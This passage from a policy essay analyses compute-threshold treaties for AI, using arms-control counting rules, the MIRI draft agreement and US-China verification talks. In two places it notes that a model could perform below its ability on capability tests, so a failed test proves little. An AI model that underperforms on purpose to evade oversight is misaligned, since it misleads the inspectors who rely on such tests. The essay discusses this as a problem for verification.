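Missiles of one type are also nearly identical, so a test of one is good evidence about the others. Two training runs that use 10^25 FLOP have only that total in common. The inspector would have to treat all runs of that size as one type, although published models differ many-fold in efficiency. If the inspector defined types more narrowly, by architecture or training method, the rival would have to disclose those details, which it wants to keep secret.

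A treaty could make some AI tests visible by requiring each side to give notice of large training runs, as SALT II did for certain missile launches, and then to test each finished model jointly. But the experiments that lead to a better method can be small, as Barnett's study of published innovations showed. A rival could use only existing methods in its notified runs until it was ready to use the new one.

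### Knowing the charge in advance

A government could work out how much of its allowance a new missile would use before building it, and it had considerable control over that amount because it controlled the tests. An AI developer would have much less control, because the amount counted against its limit would rise whenever someone else published a more efficient method. A training run that looked well within the limit when the developer planned it might count as a violation by the time it finished.

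The treaty could fix the maximum it assigns to each model on the day training starts. That would be fair to a developer that never changes its model, but others could improve theirs later with new post-training methods. Carter told Gromyko about a similar loophole. A state could test a new missile with one warhead, then fit it with a MIRV system already flown on another missile. He proposed closing the loophole by banning tests of new missiles, apart from a few named exceptions. A ban on new post-training methods would be much harder to verify, because the work takes little compute and doesn't change the number or type of chips.

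### Who would pay for an overcharge

Lowenthal's figures help to explain why both sides could consider a maximum rule. The rule would have added 2,200 warheads to the American count for Minuteman III and 2,204 to the Soviet count for the SS-18, so neither government could claim that it was designed to penalise only its own side. Counting Poseidon too would have added at least another 1,280 warheads to the American count.

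Charging every developer with the best public efficiency would affect developers much less evenly. A developer that already uses the best public methods would be charged accurately. A typical developer would be charged with about 6.4 times its real effective compute, and one with a hidden lead would be charged with too little. If one state's developers were generally more efficient, most of the overcharge would fall on the other state, which would probably object. Even if that state accepted the treaty, its developers would have a strong reason to adopt the best methods quickly, just as a state charged with seven warheads would have a reason to install all seven.

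A developer whose model is charged with more capability than it has might invite inspectors to test the model and ask for a lower charge. START I gave missile owners a similar option, but they could support their case by destroying a piece of hardware. An AI developer would have to show that its model lacks an ability, and a failed test doesn't prove this because the model may have performed below its ability.

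## Writing a compute threshold that stays valid as methods improve

A compute threshold matches a capability limit only for the training methods its drafters had in mind. Treaty drafters can allow for better methods by setting a low threshold, lowering it over time, or trying to slow the improvement in methods. One draft agreement from 2025 combines all three approaches.

### What the proposed bans would let through

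*How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals that would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10^25, while Anthony Aguirre and a group led by Andrea Miotti both chose 10^27.

A ban rests on a worst-case view if even an unusually efficient developer couldn't break the capability limit with a legal run. It rests on a central view if that holds only for a typical developer. The table takes a run just below each ban and applies the margins from the worked case, 3.2 for typical methods and 42 for a 95% bound:

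| Ban above (FLOP) | Proposal | Score with typical methods | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 1.35 | 1.79 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1.74 | 2.18 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 2.51 | 2.95 |

With a treaty limit of 2.40, the ban at 10^24 is clearly a worst-case number. Even with a 5% chance of a 100-fold hidden lead, its 99% bound is only about 2.35. The ban at 10^25 passes the 95% test but fails that stricter one, with a bound of 2.74. At 10^27, a typical developer could break the limit legally, so the number makes sense only for a higher limit and a central view. (The curve behind these scores reflects models from 2024, so all of them are too low for current methods.)

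Aguirre and Miotti's group also require a licence above 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP at which their bans apply. The licence then serves as the worst-case trigger and the ban as the central-case trigger. Scher and colleagues also set the monitoring threshold at a hundredth of the prohibition threshold, but both are a thousand times lower, at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

Earlier proposals started lower still. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists proposed thresholds for regulation of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Miotti co-wrote the 10^21 proposal in 2023, so his starting point for regulation rose 10,000-fold in two years, although better methods were a reason to lower it. This is probably because ordinary training runs had grown, and a rule that covers thousands of harmless models is hard to defend. Regulators face the same pressure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance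 of AI Compute*, notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the threshold would not correspond to a constant level of capability.

### The draft agreement with a ban at 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for MIRI. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its rules for training are:

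| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of older models | Banned |

Before a run in the monitored band, the developer must show a technical body its training code, its data and its estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and must hand over copies of the model on request. The technical body counts either the plain total of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its figure by changing number formats.

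The lower threshold matches what a small cluster can do. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility, so an unmonitored cluster would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they argue from existing models. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had appeared innocuous, and DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24. They set the ban's threshold slightly below DeepSeek-V3's figure to leave a buffer for better algorithms. Because their evidence concerns only methods that people had already tried, the buffer has to cover any new ones.

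The buffer is a factor of three when measured from DeepSeek-V3. It would last a year if efficiency improves 3× a year, under six months at 10×, and about three months at 60×. An inspector who regards every model of mid-2025 as safe could instead measure from Grok-3, which was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That buffer is a factor of 460 and would last 2.7 years at 10×. But if Grok-3 was inefficient for its size, a more efficient developer would use up the buffer sooner.

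The post-training limit would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, whose post-training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, but not the preference training of Tülu 405B or the distillation of R1 into a smaller model. Both took less than 10^21 FLOP, well below the level at which monitoring starts. A developer could therefore apply each year's low-compute post-training methods to Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 38 times as much compute as the ban allows for a new model.

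### Banning what people already use

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. They include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download. If these models have caused no catastrophe, it seems odd to forbid training similar ones.

The draft doesn't forbid anyone to use existing models. It accepts that nobody could recall weights that are already public, and it aims to preserve the benefits of current AI. The ban applies to new training, and a new run of the same size would use newer methods and produce a more capable model. The draft also points out that arms treaties have often set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

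This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but companies still couldn't train a replacement for an ageing model, even one no more capable than the original, unless they could do it with less compute. The draft does allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

### How fast a fixed limit decays

To hold capability constant, a threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, then after t years

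new threshold = old threshold / r^t

*The Closing Window* gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for r. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, three years of progress would require these changes:

| Efficiency progress | Fall needed | New threshold (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 10× a year | 1,000-fold | 10^21 | 18 hours |
| 60× a year | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

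In the lower two rows, the ban threshold is below the level at which monitoring starts. The technical body would have to lower that level too, along with the maximum size of cluster that people may own without supervision.

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the 60× rate comes from much larger models. At the slower pace estimated for runs of 10^18 FLOP, the threshold would need to fall only about sevenfold over three years.

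The draft's numbers are already out of date. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, a developer in December 2026 could match an August 2025 run of 10^24 FLOP with only 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At 60× a year, the developer would need 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, an amount for which the draft requires no approval.

A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s because of its large cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 is less conspicuous because it fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. At full speed, it would take about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but less than three hours to reach 10^21. With a threshold as low as 10^21, declarations cover only the developers that choose to make them.

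### Who lowers the limit

A threshold has to remain valid until the next revision, so it must start lower if revisions are infrequent. In the 2023 treaty that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If methods improve 10× a year, a threshold revised annually must be set ten times lower than methods require on the day of the meeting. With revisions every two months, the factor is only 1.5.

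Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto.

Scher and colleagues think requiring consensus protects the limits against pressure to relax them. It also protects a limit that has become too loose, because a government that benefits from the loose limit can block every cut. A treaty could instead include a yearly reduction that takes effect unless both governments agree to suspend it. The European AI Act allows updates but, as Ansari points out, has no such formula.

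The technical body would also need to know how far to cut the threshold, which it could estimate by testing models from the monitored band. Each test would link a measured capability to a known amount of compute, a known method and a date, and together the results would form a new calibration curve. They could also help settle whether better methods bring larger gains at larger scales. Ho and colleagues couldn't analyse this because they had too few suitable models spanning several orders of magnitude. The monitored band spans two orders of magnitude, with exact figures for every run. But a curve based on approved methods can't show what a secret method would achieve.

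### Whether compute caps slow the search for better methods

A cap on compute might help keep the threshold valid by slowing the experiments that lead to better methods. Barnett tested this by examining how many of the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would still have been possible under various caps.

He considered two kinds of cap, one on the total operations a researcher may use and one on the speed of the hardware a researcher may own. Capping operations at the level used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would capping hardware at the speed of eight H100 chips. The two caps affect different kinds of work. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, needed almost no operations but used hardware as fast as 50 H100s. The Transformer experiments used far more operations but ran on a machine less than a tenth as fast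 as one H100.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. He thinks his counts overstate the caps' effect, because researchers with limited compute would waste less of it. In one of his examples, a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month would be enough to run the Transformer experiments 25 times.

His count also treats every innovation as equally important. The switch to Transformers brought one of the largest efficiency gains of the period, and it took so little compute to develop that either cap would have allowed it. Researchers short of compute might even turn to methods that suit small training runs, and those methods undermine a compute threshold the most.

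Caps could work better in future for two reasons. The hardware used for these innovations has become about twice as fast each year, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. The study also leaves out post-training and anything companies don't publish, and some of that work may need far more compute. But for now, a government that wants to slow efficiency progress would have to restrict the research directly.

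### Restricting the research

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on methods for training outside monitored sites and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues are "not excited" about restricting research but see no alternative. They argue that steady progress would eventually allow dangerous AI to be trained on consumer computers, and that a single discovery could allow it to be trained below the threshold without warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

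If restrictions worked perfectly, there would be no progress after the calibration curve's date, and the margin would only have to cover differences between developers. For a one-year-old curve, this would reduce the 95% margin from 234 to about 11.

Nobody has tried such a ban on AI research, so the evidence comes from other fields. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed not to carry out certain dangerous genetic experiments. The United States treated cryptography as a munition until 1996. Scher and colleagues warn that such precedents show that a rule can be put into practice, not that it will work. Cryptography is a discouraging case because American academics published public-key methods in the 1970s despite the controls.

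*The Closing Window* describes how restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to states that won't cooperate, and governments might refuse inspectors access to classified programmes. Restrictions on people would also matter much less if AI systems did the research, and OpenAI's models already do some of it.

A research ban could also prolong a cheating state's secret lead. Such leads now shrink as public researchers rediscover the methods behind them. If those researchers stop looking, the lead could last as long as the treaty, though the state would have to make its discoveries without new public papers to draw on.

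### Terms that could narrow the margin

Other measures would reduce the inspector's uncertainty without stopping research. The table shows their estimated effects in the worked case. These estimates rest on illustrative assumptions, because nobody has measured any of the actual effects.

| Measure | Assumed effect | 95% margin before | 95% margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compute accounting | Removes a typical counting error of 1.4× | 45 | 42 |
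| Shared calibration runs | The curve is one month old instead of six | 42 | 13 |
| Inspection of training code | Halves the spread in efficiency, in powers of ten | 42 | 15 |
| Interviews with researchers | Cut the chance of a 100-fold hidden lead from 5% to 1% | 107 | 49 |

Counting compute more exactly would do the least to keep a threshold valid, because compute is already the best-known number in the calculation. If an inspector learns that a developer used exactly 1.00 × 10^25 FLOP rather than roughly that amount, the efficiency factor is as uncertain as before. Exact accounting would still help check for false declarations. Ansari notes that European and American rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves. H100 chips contain counters that could track operations, but these were designed for debugging and can be tampered with. Purpose-built meters would take between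 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even at 3× a year, methods would improve about 400-fold over the shortest of those timelines, which is five and a half years.

If both sides regularly did calibration runs, training models with known compute and letting each other test them, they could keep the curve relating compute to capability up to date. The runs would reduce uncertainty about the field's progress, but not about a developer that held back its best methods to look average.

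**Training code.** An inspector who can read the code and data knows which method the developer used. Models trained with the same method should differ much less than published models do. The small prediction errors in Krajewski and colleagues' work suggest this, but they come from one team's small models, so the assumption that knowing the method halves the spread is a guess. Halving the spread and calibrating monthly would bring the margin down to about 4.

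**Interviews.** The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Interviewing that many people is practical, but the improvement in the table requires interviews to expose a real hidden lead about 81% of the time. That is a lot to expect when the draft lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might do more to encourage honesty.

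*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish an audited breakdown of all their computing, including experiments, perhaps every two weeks. In its examples, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without restrictions and 20% under an agreement to slow down. The breakdown would also show how much output from customer use goes back into training, which an ordinary count of training operations leaves out.

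Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to show whether a large research programme has shrunk, but not to rule out a discovery. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which at full speed could repeat the Transformer experiments more than 10,000 times a day.

### Testing models in place of limiting compute

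Given these margins, some critics would rather not rely on compute at all. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Sara Hooker's argument that compute is a weak proxy for risk because scaling laws are patterns in past data, not laws of nature. The worked case supports her argument, since the calibration curve's 95% margin would grow to about 760,000 if nobody updated it for three years, and a threshold that allowed for this would ban nearly all training.

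The alternatives also have problems. Heim and Koessler argue that architectures and algorithms are hard to quantify and that data quality has no standard measure. Parameters are easy to count, but their number adds little information beyond compute because the two mostly rise and fall together.

Testing the finished model is the most direct option, because it measures the capability the treaty is meant to limit and requires no estimate of efficiency. But small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and testers can't anticipate every dangerous use. AISI has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher quoted in the same review, argues that failing a test is better evidence than passing one. A model that can't answer biology questions probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, while one that can answer them may still be no use in a laboratory.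 Relying on a failed test assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could complete the laboratory work. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly. They limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will do before training it, and a test afterwards comes too late if the developer has already copied the weights. This is a good argument for requiring permission before a large run, but it doesn't show that a run below the threshold is safe, so tests are still needed there. The inspector could also test successively larger models to decide whether to permit the next one.

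### What the United States and China have discussed

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology would let the two countries do this without trusting each other.

The two governments have since taken some smaller steps, none of which limits training compute. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that they also planned further talks on the technology's risks and benefits by November. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary said they had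 agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn the goals of an agreement into "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure itself, and says that these mechanisms vary in maturity. A statement that a developer used less than 10^24 FLOP is a checkable claim, but a statement that its model is below some level of capability becomes one only when someone can test the model.

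*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An equal limit on compute could leave the country with worse methods in that position, and a ban on research would make it harder for that country to catch up. A government that believed its methods were worse would therefore have good reason to refuse the research restrictions that keep the threshold valid.
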